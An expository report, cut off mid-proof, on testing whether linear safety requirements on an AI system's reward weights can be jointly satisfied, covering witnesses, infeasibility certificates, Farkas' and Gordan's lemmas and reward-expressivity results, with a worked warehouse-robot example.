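# Checking whether safety constraints on an AI system's reward or policy parameters can all be satisfied together

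## The question and the terms it uses

Designers often want an AI system to meet several requirements. For example, a robot should finish its work, break nothing, and stop when a person tells it to. Many such requirements can be written as constraints on numbers that the designer or the training process sets. These numbers may be reward weights, which determine how much each kind of outcome counts, or policy parameters, which determine how the system acts. The constraints are jointly feasible if at least one setting of the numbers satisfies all of them. If no such setting exists, they are infeasible, and no amount of training or data will produce a system that meets them all. Mathematicians have long studied this problem as part of optimisation, and AI safety researchers can use their methods, though the limits of those methods still apply.

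The problem tends to surface during training. In a small example from Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, a neural network learns to drive round a track by imitating recorded driving, under two constraints. The first caps the car's total acceleration, including braking. The second requires the car, when a pedestrian is in sight, to brake hard enough to stop within the free distance ahead, which at speed v and distance d means a deceleration of at least v²/2d. If the car is moving at 10 metres per second with 5 metres left, it must brake at 10 m/s² or more, so if the cap is 6 m/s², no network can satisfy both constraints. When Andrews and colleagues gave the two constraints equal priority in training, the network satisfied neither exactly and the collision rate was 14%. A designer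 who saw only that figure might well conclude that the network needed longer training.

The usual training signals do little to show whether violations persist because the optimiser is weak or because the constraints contradict each other. Many methods give each constraint a multiplier, a non-negative number that scales the constraint before the method adds it to the training objective, and raise the multiplier for as long as the violation lasts. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that where no policy can bring the safety cost of a state under its limit, training drives the multiplier to infinity. But a multiplier also rises while a slow optimiser is approaching a good solution, and a finite run may end before the difference is clear. The troubleshooting table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both kinds of fault. A constraint cost may oscillate because the multiplier updates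 are too aggressive or lag behind, which retuning the updates can fix. A control barrier function, which corrects each action to keep the system inside a safe region, may leave no permissible action because the barrier is too strict or the range of actions is too small, a fault that retuning the multiplier updates would not remove.

### Environments, rewards and regions

Much of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a small island drawn on a grid: each square is a state, and a step to a neighbouring square is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "next to the water, step inland with probability 1". Policy parameters are the numbers that define the policy.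 On a small grid they can be the probabilities themselves; in the driving example they are the weights of the neural network. (In a known environment a designer can also describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair.)

The reward in this setting is usually linear, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the vector w holds the reward weights. On the island, the features record the colour of the square, and the weights are 50 for the green goal, −1 for a white square and −50 for a blue one. An agent with these weights takes a short route to the goal but will cross some extra white squares to avoid a blue one. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, including the output of a neural network, so linearity is not a severe restriction on the designer.

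The running example is a hypothetical warehouse robot. Its reward has three weights: t for completing a task, b for avoiding a breakage, and s for obeying a stop request. The designer has three requirements for these weights.

- **Care: b > 2t.** By rushing, the robot could finish two extra tasks at the price of one broken item. Rushing must not pay.
- **Obedience: 2s > 3b.** Two stop requests may arrive while the robot is steadying a shelf, and three items may fall if it obeys them. Obeying both must still earn more than saving the three items.
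- **Work: 3t > s.** In the time it takes to block a corridor, draw a stop request and obey it, the robot could finish three tasks. The tasks must earn more, or the robot has a reason to get itself stopped.

The last two requirements have counterparts in the literature on corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Three of these require the agent to shut down when asked, to have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal. The obedience requirement is a crude version of the first. The work requirement guards against a robot that provokes a shutdown request to collect the reward for obeying it.

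Each choice of (t, b, s) is a point in three-dimensional space, so the question can be stated geometrically. A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. For example, the half-space for the care requirement contains (1, 3, 5) but not (1, 1, 2). A polytope is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, such as the wedge of points that meet both the care and obedience requirements. Many authors use the word only for regions of finite size, but here it also covers unbounded ones. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Every polytope is convex. For example, the wedge contains (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 7), so it also contains their midpoint, (1, 3.5, 6). The set of numbers x with x² ≥ 1 is not convex, because it contains −1 and 1 but not 0, which lies between them.

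Polytopes arise even when the designer has written no inequalities. Brown and colleagues use Ng and Russell's earlier result that the reward weights under which a given policy is optimal form a polytope, with one half-space for each comparison between an action that is best under the policy and an alternative. The all-zero weights always belong to this polytope, because every policy is optimal when every reward is zero. Requirements of the form "at least as much as" can therefore have a solution that is useless in practice, so the robot's requirements use a strict ">", which all-zero weights fail.

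### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains that a system "cannot meet its safety constraints" may have any of three questions in mind.

Joint feasibility is the question of whether any single parameter setting satisfies every constraint on the list. It concerns only the list, so asking it doesn't require a trained model.

Verification means checking whether a given model satisfies the list, and for linear rewards it can take very little computation. For each state, Brown and colleagues compute the difference in expected discounted features between an action that is optimal for the human and one that is not. They stack these differences as the rows of a matrix Δ. Let w′ be the robot's reward weights. If every entry of Δw′ is positive, then a robot that acts optimally under w′ also acts optimally under the human's weights. In the island example, two questions are enough,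 each about which of two paths the robot prefers.

Finding the best setting that satisfies the constraints is optimisation. *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe) defines an optimal point as a vector with the smallest objective value among all those that satisfy the constraints. If no vector satisfies them, there is no optimal point. Chinneck (2007) remarks in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* that sometimes any feasible solution will do, so a designer may not need an optimal one. He adds that feasibility and optimality can be the same question. For example, whether any safe policy has an objective value below 10 is a question about the optimal value, but it is also a feasibility question with one more constraint.

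If a model passes verification, the constraints are jointly feasible, because that model's parameters satisfy all of them. If it fails, other parameters might still satisfy them. Even failures by several models therefore don't show that the list of constraints is faulty, though some recent results could suggest it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated several hundred thousand requests that set one value against another. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model spec, which sets out how those models should behave. The checkers flagged all five models on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1% of a sample where the models disagreed strongly with one another.

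Zhang and colleagues argue that when such different answers all fail, the fault often lies in the spec. In one of their cases, a user asks for information that is risky but has legitimate research uses. Answering breaks the safety principles, but refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions". The diagnosis is plausible, and more so when the clashing principles are read side by side, but it isn't proven. A sixth answer, perhaps a partial one, might comply with everything even though the five they checked did not. The checkers were three language models, any two of which agreed on roughly 70% of verdicts, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a flag.

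### What counts as evidence

One witness, meaning a parameter setting that satisfies every constraint, is enough to show that the constraints can all be satisfied together. Anyone can check a witness by substituting it into the constraints, so it does not matter whether a solver or a guess produced it. Showing that no witness exists requires a different kind of evidence.

Nayebi provides a list to try this on. His agent has five reward weights in strictly descending order, α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0, for deference to the human, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the ordinary task. His theorem needs three further inequalities:

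α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

Here B bounds the size of the task reward, and c_min is a constant that is at least −1 and less than 0. If B = 1 and c_min = −1, the weights (7, 5, 4, 3, 1) satisfy every constraint, because they are in descending order and the three inequalities become 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2. The list of constraints is therefore feasible for those constants. Whether an agent with such weights would be safe is a separate question that depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

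A "no" answer means that every point violates at least one constraint, so no single point can prove it. Proving it takes a certificate of infeasibility, which is data, usually one multiplier per constraint, that anyone can use to check that no solution exists. For example, the constraints x > 3 and x < 2 can be written as x − 3 > 0 and 2 − x > 0. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them cancels the x and leaves −1 > 0, which is false, so no x satisfies both constraints. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1).

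*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) makes the general case for requiring software to provide such evidence. The paper uses "witness" and "certificate" interchangeably, but this report uses "witness" for feasibility and "certificate" for infeasibility. The paper's opening example is colouring the points of a network with two colours so that every link joins different colours. A program that answers "yes" should also output the colouring, and one that answers "no" should output a closed loop with an odd number of links, because colours that alternate round such a loop must clash where it closes. The user only needs to see why this loop rules out a colouring, not how the program found it or that every uncolourable network contains one. A small program can check this evidence, and it is far easier to get right than the program it checks.

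A failed search for a feasible point does not show whether one exists. For non-linear problems, Chinneck says the status is certain if the solver detects feasibility and unknown if it cannot find a feasible point. He thinks it reasonable to assume that a solver decides feasibility accurately only for linear programs, where both the constraints and the objective are linear.

A solver that searches locally can stop at a point that violates a constraint even when other points satisfy it. Suppose the only constraint is x³ − 3x ≥ 3, and a solver starts at x = −2 and takes small steps that reduce the violation. It stops at x = −1, where the left-hand side equals 2, because a small step either way would increase the violation. Yet x = 3 satisfies the constraint, with a left-hand side of 18. Artelys' *Feasibility and infeasibility*, a page of the manual for the solver Knitro, warns that this can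 happen on non-convex problems and recommends restarting from a different point. AIMMS's *CONOPT Troubleshooting* says that the solver CONOPT's message "locally infeasible" can mean either that the model is infeasible or that the solver failed on a feasible one. Training a neural network is a local search of this kind, on a much larger scale.

An honest feasibility checker therefore needs three answers.

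| Answer | What makes it sound |
|---|---|
| Yes | A witness that satisfies every constraint on substitution |
| No | A certificate that rules out every setting |
| Unknown | Nothing, since it makes no claim about the list |

For hard problems, a checker often reaches a "no" through a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original. But a solution of the relaxation may break one of the original constraints, so it counts as a witness only after it has been checked against all of them. A checker that always answered "unknown" would be sound, because that answer is never wrong, but it would be useless. The damaging error is to report "infeasible" when the search has only run out of time.

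Any two of the warehouse robot's three requirements can be satisfied together. With the weights in the order (t, b, s), care and obedience have the witness (1, 3, 5), since 3 > 2 and 10 > 9. Care and work have (1, 3, 2), since 3 > 2 and 3 > 2. Obedience and work have (1, 1, 2), since 4 > 3 and 3 > 2. A reviewer who checked only pairs would find no conflict, but each of these settings breaks the remaining requirement, so none is a witness for the full list. The weights (1, 2, 3) come closer and turn all three requirements into exact equalities. A solver that allows for rounding error could report them as a solution, although they satisfy none of the strict inequalities. These four settings don't establish whether all three requirements can be satisfied together, so the answer on this evidence is "unknown".

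## Turning requirements into inequalities on reward weights

A requirement on reward weights usually begins as a sentence about behaviour, such as "don't rush if rushing breaks things". To turn it into an inequality, the designer identifies the two courses of action it compares, counts the features of each, and subtracts one set of counts from the other.

### From a preference to a half-space

A trajectory is the sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that a robot passes through. Its discounted return adds up the rewards along the way and multiplies the reward at step i by γⁱ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because R(s) = w·φ(s), the weights come out of the sum:

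γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γⁿR(sₙ) = w·(γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … + γⁿφ(sₙ)) = w·Φ

The vector Φ is the trajectory's feature count. It depends on the trajectory and on γ, but not on w. "Prefer trajectory A to trajectory B" then means

w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Once the two trajectories are fixed, the difference in brackets is a list of known numbers, so the preference is one linear inequality in w and its solutions form a half-space.

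The warehouse robot's requirements all arise in this way. Its features count tasks completed, breakages avoided and stop requests obeyed, with weights (t, b, s). Without discounting, the subtraction looks like this:

| Requirement | Preferred count | Rejected count | Difference | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | (3, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | b − 2t > 0 |
| Obedience | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, −3, 2) | 2s − 3b > 0 |
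| Work | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, −1) | 3t − s > 0 |

Discounting changes the coefficients but leaves the inequalities linear. Suppose γ = 0.9, the rushed run gains its two extra tasks at steps 1 and 2, and the breakage would come at step 3. The tasks then add 0.9t + 0.81t = 1.71t to the return and the breakage subtracts 0.729b, so the care requirement becomes b > 2.35t, rounded to two decimals. Changing γ or the timing of events changes the constraints, so the designer must check again whether they can all be satisfied together.

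### From an optimal policy to a list of half-spaces

"This policy must be optimal" looks like a much larger demand, because the policy has to do at least as well as every other policy. With four states and three actions there are 3⁴ = 81 policies that choose one action per state, so there would be 80 comparisons. Ng and Russell's result from 2000 needs far fewer. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature count when the robot starts in state s, takes action a once, and follows the policy from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

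w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there, and every alternative b. Single departures are enough because of the policy improvement theorem: if some other policy does better, then changing the action in just one state already brings a gain. In the example, four states with two alternatives each give 8 inequalities.

For a finite environment, Ng and Russell wrote the condition in matrix form as (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a. R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those for always taking action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore means that the average value of the next state is at least as high when following the policy as when taking action a.

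For example, suppose a robot moves between two squares, a dry one with reward d and a wet one with reward q, and can stay or cross at each step. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The designer wants the robot to stay on the dry square and to cross whenever it is on the wet one. Starting on the dry square, this policy gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to the dry square and none to the wet one. If the robot crosses once and then follows the policy, it gets 9.1 dry visits and 0.9 wet visits. The difference in (dry, wet) visits is (0.9, −0.9), so the policy is at least as good only if 0.9d − 0.9q ≥ 0, or d ≥ q. Starting on the wet square, the policy gives (9, 1) and staying there once before following it gives (8.1, 1.9), so the inequality is again d ≥ q.

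Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards that pass all these inequalities the consistent reward set of the policy. Belonging to this set is necessary but not sufficient for a robot's reward to be safe. For example, the reward d = q = 1 belongs to the set, yet it makes every policy optimal, including one that keeps the robot in the wet forever. Brown and colleagues therefore use strict inequalities in their test, Δw′ > 0, and call the region that satisfies them the aligned reward polytope. On the two-square floor, this region is d > q.

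### Why zero weights pass, and how to exclude them

All the inequalities above are homogeneous (they have no constant term), so w = 0 turns each non-strict one into 0 ≥ 0. A checker given only homogeneous, non-strict inequalities will therefore always find them satisfiable. Forbidding w = 0 doesn't solve the problem, because the weights (1, 2, 3) make every warehouse requirement an exact tie and so still satisfy the non-strict versions.

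Strict inequalities exclude both of these cases, but linear programming solvers generally accept only non-strict ones. The usual remedy is to replace each constraint a·w > 0 with a·w ≥ 1. This works because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference. If some w satisfies every strict inequality in a finite list, and the smallest left-hand side is m, then w/m satisfies every new constraint. For example, the weights (1, 2.1, 3.2) satisfy care and obedience with left-hand sides of 0.1 each. Multiplying the weights by ten gives (10, 21, 32), and both left-hand sides become 1.

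Another way is to bound the weights, for example between −1 and 1, and find the largest ε such that a·w ≥ ε for every constraint. The strict inequalities have a solution exactly when this ε is positive. It is then the margin by which the solution satisfies its tightest constraint, and a designer should distrust a margin as small as the solver's rounding error.

### When one value must outrank another

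A designer may want one value to outrank another by a set margin. If the margin is a difference, such as s ≥ b + 10, the constraint has a constant term and rules out setting every weight to zero. But the difference means little until the designer has fixed the scale, because multiplying every weight by 100 turns a difference of 0.1 into 10 without changing the robot's behaviour. A ratio, such as s > 1.5b, means the same at every scale.

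The weight gaps in Nayebi's corrigibility theorem are of the second kind, and they come from comparing a worst case with a best case. The agent maximises α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The deference score U₁ is +1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Truthfulness scores +1 or −1, the switch-access and low-impact terms are penalties between −1 and 0, and the task scores between −B and B. Waiting never disables the switch, so at worst an agent that waits gets α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅. At best, an agent that doesn't wait gets −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. Waiting is always better if the first number exceeds the second:

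2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ > 0

Dividing by two gives the first of the three gaps. The second comes from replacing a lie with a true message, and the third from replacing a message that has some impact with one that has none. The third gap, |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ > 0, must hold for every impact penalty that can occur, so c_min must be the non-zero penalty closest to zero. If that penalty is −0.01 and B = 1, the impact weight α₄ must be more than 200 times the task weight α₅.

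Lists of this form always have a solution. Each inequality bounds one weight from below in terms of weights further down the ranking, so the designer can set α₅ = 1, choose α₄ large enough, and work upwards. The warehouse robot's requirements have no lowest-ranked weight to start from, because they put breakages above tasks, stop requests above breakages, and tasks above stop requests. This cycle alone doesn't prove that the requirements conflict, since x > ½y and y > ½x also form a cycle and x = y = 1 satisfies both.

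In Nayebi's extension to several rounds, a change in one round can affect the rewards of all later rounds, so each margin must exceed E = 2γM/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ bounds the reward of a single round. For a fixed γ, these constraints are still linear in the weights. Nayebi claims in the appendix that they can all hold together if γ is below both 1/2 and |c_min|/(2 + |c_min|), and argues for this by raising one weight at a time. The second bound is 1/3 when c_min = −1.

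The claim fails when the constraints are combined. The first three weights must each exceed α₄, so M is always more than 4α₄. If γ = 0.2 and c_min = −1, the third margin, α₄ − 2Bα₅, must exceed E = ½M. No weights can satisfy this, because the margin is less than α₄ and ½M is more than 2α₄. By the same comparison, γ must be below |c_min|/(8 + |c_min|), which is at most 1/9. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards for larger discount factors, and a designer would need to do this at a much lower γ than the appendix suggests. The one-round theorem isn't affected.

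### Testing a robot against the polytope

The tester can sometimes run the test Δw′ > 0 without reading the robot's weights w′ directly. Brown and colleagues show that, with k features, the tester can recover the weights by asking for the robot's rewards in at most k suitable states and solving linear equations. The tester can instead ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers, and each answer shows which side of a hyperplane the weights lie on.

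Many rows of Δ are usually redundant, as the second inequality on the two-square floor was. The tester can find them one at a time with linear programming, by removing a row and minimising its left-hand side subject to the remaining rows. If the minimum still meets the removed row's bound, the other rows imply that row and it can stay out. Otherwise the tester puts it back.

Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. Its states are continuous, so they couldn't list every state and action, and they built the rows from preferences between pairs of trajectories. A synthetic human with a known reward supplied the preferences. The best tests classified every reward in the evaluation set correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 preferences supplied. Collecting more than about 50 preferences hardly improved accuracy. In a small pilot with preference labels from real people,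 the resulting test was 72% accurate. The perfect scores therefore show that the geometry works when the preferences follow a single reward, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it works with noisy labels from people.

The test checks one robot, whereas the requirements are jointly feasible if the polytope contains at least one set of weights. When the human's reward is known, the polytope always contains the human's own weights, because every row is derived from the preferences they imply. The polytope can be empty only if no single reward produced the rows, for example because several people wrote the requirements or one person gave inconsistent answers.

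### Behaviour that no reward can produce

A designer may know which policies are acceptable without having a reward in mind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when there is a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, such as the present state and action. They let the designer choose a separate reward for every state-action pair, so there are as many unknowns as pairs. A policy's value from the starting state is R·ρ, where R is the vector of these rewards and ρ is the policy's occupancy measure, so every comparison between two policies is again a linear inequality in R. If no choice of R produces the behaviour, no reward built from fewer features of the state can.

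Their central example has two states and two actions. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and name the other three policies in the same way. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, so the agent must use each action in exactly one state. This is the pattern that logicians call exclusive or, XOR for short. Suppose that either action moves the agent to the other state. These are the only deterministic transitions that fit the numbers in a later treatment of the example by Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. If xᵢ is the reward for action i in the first state and yⱼ the reward for action j in the second, the value of πᵢⱼ is

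Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ)/(1 − γ²)

Adding the values in pairs gives V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, because each side contains each of the four rewards once. But the task requires V₁₂ > V₁₁ and V₂₁ > V₂₂, and adding these gives V₁₂ + V₂₁ > V₁₁ + V₂₂. No reward can therefore satisfy both inequalities, and the multipliers (1, 1) used to add them are a certificate of infeasibility. Abel and colleagues state that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't make the task feasible. If either action can be optimal in each state, then every combination of actions is optimal.

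The same obstacle appears in a more natural example, where a robot on a grid should pick any one of the four directions and keep to it. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four constant policies better than all others.

Abel and colleagues distinguish two versions of the requirement. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to have the same, optimal value. The loose version lets their values differ, as long as each acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the two-state example, suppose every policy is acceptable except π₂₂. The strict version can't be satisfied, because if the other three values are equal, the sum implies that V₂₂ equals them too. The loose version can be satisfied with a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The XOR task can't satisfy either version, since the argument by addition doesn't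 depend on V₁₂ and V₂₁ being equal.

### A linear program that finds the reward or reports that there is none

Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in a single state. With four states, three actions and two acceptable policies, there are 79 unacceptable policies, of which at most 16 are in the fringe.

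Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because an agent can reach an optimal policy from any other policy by changing one action at a time without losing value. Suppose every acceptable policy is worth more than every fringe policy, but some unacceptable policy is optimal. A path of improvements from an acceptable policy to that optimum would have to enter the fringe, and that step would lose value, which is a contradiction. The optimum is therefore acceptable, and the path to it from any unacceptable policy crosses the fringe. So each unacceptable policy is worth no more than some fringe policy, and hence less than every acceptable one.

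For the strict version, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value.
3. Require each fringe policy to be worth at least ε less than the acceptable ones.
4. Maximise ε. If the maximum is positive, return the reward, and otherwise report that none exists.

The ε excludes the all-zero reward. The published pseudocode does not limit the size of the rewards, so whenever a positive ε is possible, it can grow without bound. An implementation needs a limit, such as rewards between −1 and 1. With that limit, the algorithm decides feasibility in time polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the set of acceptable policies.

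To see how often tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set held two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward. More sets were expressible under the loose version than under the strict one, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they drew. The results show that inexpressible tasks are common among arbitrary ones, but they don't measure how often a sensible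 requirement fails, because designers don't choose policies at random.

The method also depends on rewards that can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when rewards can take only finitely many values, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Their proof restricts rewards to 0 and 1 and encodes a logic puzzle. Two states represent a statement and its negation, and an action leads to either with equal chance. A constraint on that action forces one state to have reward 1 and the other 0. Further constraints require at least one of three chosen states to have reward 1. Finding the rewards then amounts to deciding which statements are true. A designer who allows only a few reward values, perhaps to make the rewards easier to read, can turn an easy feasibility problem into a hard one.

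### One reward for several environments

A robot may have to work in several buildings with the same reward. To check whether one reward can satisfy the constraints from every building, the designer puts them all into one linear program. Abel and colleagues prove that the combined constraints from several environments can be infeasible even when each environment's constraints have a solution on their own.

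In their proof, the task is to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the first state must have the higher reward. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects, so the second state must have the higher reward. Each requirement can be met alone, but they contradict each other. The example relies on rewards that depend only on the state. If the designer could also reward actions, a reward of 1 for the right action in each state would work in both environments. The authors suspect that similar conflicts exist for those richer rewards, but they don't prove it.

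Brown and colleagues also suggest combining several environments by intersecting their aligned reward polytopes. The intersection can't be empty, because it always contains the human's own weights. Those weights stay the same in every building, even though the best behaviour under them may vary. If the designer instead fixes the behaviour, different buildings may require different rewards, so the intersection could be empty.

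### Several rewards, or a longer memory

The XOR task becomes possible if the designer uses more than one reward. Miura allows several rewards, each with a minimum, and counts a policy as acceptable if its value reaches the minimum for every reward. Two are enough for XOR. The first reward gives 1 for each use of action 2 and must total at least 2. The second gives −1 for each use and must total at least −8. Together they require the discounted number of uses to lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is about 4.7 for π₁₂, about 5.3 for π₂₁, 0 for π₁₁ and 10 for π₂₂, so only π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable.

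Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and each reward with its minimum return defines a half-space. One half-space can separate the acceptable points from the others exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups, the smallest convex sets that contain them, don't overlap. In the XOR task the hulls overlap because the midpoint between π₁₂ and π₂₁ is also the midpoint between π₁₁ and π₂₂. The intersection of several half-spaces can contain every acceptable point and exclude the others whenever no unacceptable point lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. Miura proves that this condition always holds for policies that choose one action per state, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

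One drawback of the result is that its proof may use a separate reward for each unacceptable policy. Miura also gives no algorithm for checking the conditions. Because the constraints apply to averages, they also allow behaviour that the designer meant to exclude. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start and then follows either π₁₁ or π₂₂ throughout. It uses action 2 five times on average, in discounted terms, and satisfies both constraints, even though both policies are unacceptable.

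Nayebi's 2025 work on corrigibility also argues against relying on a single reward. It proves that no single reward satisfies all five corrigibility criteria throughout a certain class of environments. Those environments contain an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward, so an agent that maximises reward will take it whatever reward the designer wrote. The proof depends mainly on this action being available. Nayebi's own agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which is itself a single number, and the one-round game in which it behaves corrigibly contains no such action. Combining the parts of a reward with fixed weights doesn't give the same freedom as setting a separate minimum for each part.

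Another solution is to let the reward depend on more of the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and examines when a Markov reward can represent them. The four standard axioms of rational choice guarantee a utility for whole histories. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that step, but may not reverse the preference.

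The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. If the agent takes action 1 in the first state, the designer prefers action 2 in the second. If it takes action 2 first, the designer prefers action 1. The first four axioms still allow a reward that depends on the whole history, equal to the change in utility at each step. The designer can often add the relevant history to the state instead. For example, if the grid robot's state includes the direction it first chose, the designer can reward it for continuing in that direction. The extra states add unknowns and constraints to the linear program.

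## Deciding a linear system and proving it has no solution

Solving one linear program shows whether a finite list of linear requirements on reward weights can all be satisfied together. It also produces either weights that satisfy them all or a set of multipliers proving that no such weights exist.

Each requirement can be written as a·w > 0, where w is the vector of weights. Stacking the vectors a as the rows of a matrix A turns the whole list into Aw > 0. For the warehouse robot, w = (t, b, s), and the rows are (−2, 1, 0) for care, (0, −3, 2) for obedience and (3, 0, −1) for work.

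### The margin program

The program looks for the weights with the largest margin:

maximise ε
subject to a·w ≥ ε for every row a of A
and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight wⱼ

Setting all the weights and ε to zero satisfies every constraint, so the program always has a solution. Without the bound on the weights, any positive ε could be increased without limit.

If the best ε is positive, the weights that achieve it are a witness. If the best ε is zero, no weights satisfy the strict inequalities, because dividing any such weights by their largest absolute value would bring them within the bounds and keep every left-hand side positive, making the best ε positive.

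For the robot, multiply care by 3, obedience by 1 and work by 2, and add:

3(b − 2t) + (2s − 3b) + 2(3t − s) = 0

Each bracket must be at least ε, so 6ε ≤ 0 and the largest possible ε is zero. The three requirements therefore conflict, although any two of them are compatible. Obeying a stop request must be worth more than saving one and a half items, and saving an item must be worth more than two tasks. Obeying a stop request must then be worth more than three tasks, which the work requirement forbids.

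Suppose the designer relaxes the work requirement to 4t > s. The weights (1, 2.2, 3.5) are now a witness, with left-hand sides of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing them by 3.5 brings them within the bounds and gives a margin of about 0.057. The margin program finds the weights (3/11, 7/11, 1), for which all three left-hand sides equal 1/11, or about 0.091. Another set of multipliers proves that no weights do better:

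6(b − 2t) + 2(2s − 3b) + 3(4t − s) = s

The left-hand side is at least 11ε and s is at most 1, so ε can't exceed 1/11.

A witness may satisfy every listed requirement and still be useless to the designer. Suppose the designer instead changes the work requirement to 2t > s, which looks stricter than the original. The weights (−1, −1.9, −2.5) satisfy all three requirements, with left-hand sides of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5. A robot with these weights loses reward whenever it completes a task, avoids a breakage or obeys a stop request. The designer had assumed that t was positive without writing it down. Adding t > 0 as a fourth requirement makes the system unsolvable again, as the multipliers (3, 1, 2, 2) prove.

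### Farkas' and Gordan's lemmas

The robot's multipliers are an instance of a general rule, which Gyula Farkas proved for non-strict inequalities. Let c be the list of right-hand sides and y a list with one multiplier per constraint. Then yᵀA is the sum of the rows of A, each scaled by its multiplier.

**Farkas' lemma.** Aw ≥ c has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 has yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc > 0.

**Gordan's lemma.** Aw > 0 has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0, not all zero, has yᵀA = 0.

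In *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024) describe such results as showing that a system either has a solution or has multipliers that combine its inequalities into the contradiction 0 < 0.

One direction of each lemma has a short proof. For Farkas' lemma, suppose that y has the stated properties and that some w satisfies Aw ≥ c. Since the entries of y are non-negative, we can multiply each inequality by the corresponding entry and add the results to get yᵀAw ≥ yᵀc. The left-hand side is 0 because yᵀA = 0, but the right-hand side is positive, so no such w exists. For Gordan's lemma, suppose that y has the stated properties and that some w satisfies Aw > 0. Then yᵀAw is a sum of positive numbers with non-negative multipliers, at least one of which is positive, so it is positive, which contradicts yᵀA = 0.

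Gordan's lemma also follows from Farkas' lemma if the designer replaces each a·w > 0 with a·w ≥ 1, as solvers usually require. Every entry of c is then 1, so yᵀc is the sum of the multipliers, which is positive unless they are all zero. With the multipliers (3, 1, 2), the robot's requirements add up to the contradiction 0 ≥ 6.

It is harder to prove that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. For Gordan's lemma, each row of A can be viewed as a point in space. The weights w are a witness when every point lies strictly on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w. The proof uses the convex hull of these points.

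- **The origin lies in the hull.** Some weighted average of the rows then equals zero, and the averaging weights are the multipliers. For the robot, they are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which are (3, 1, 2) divided by their sum.
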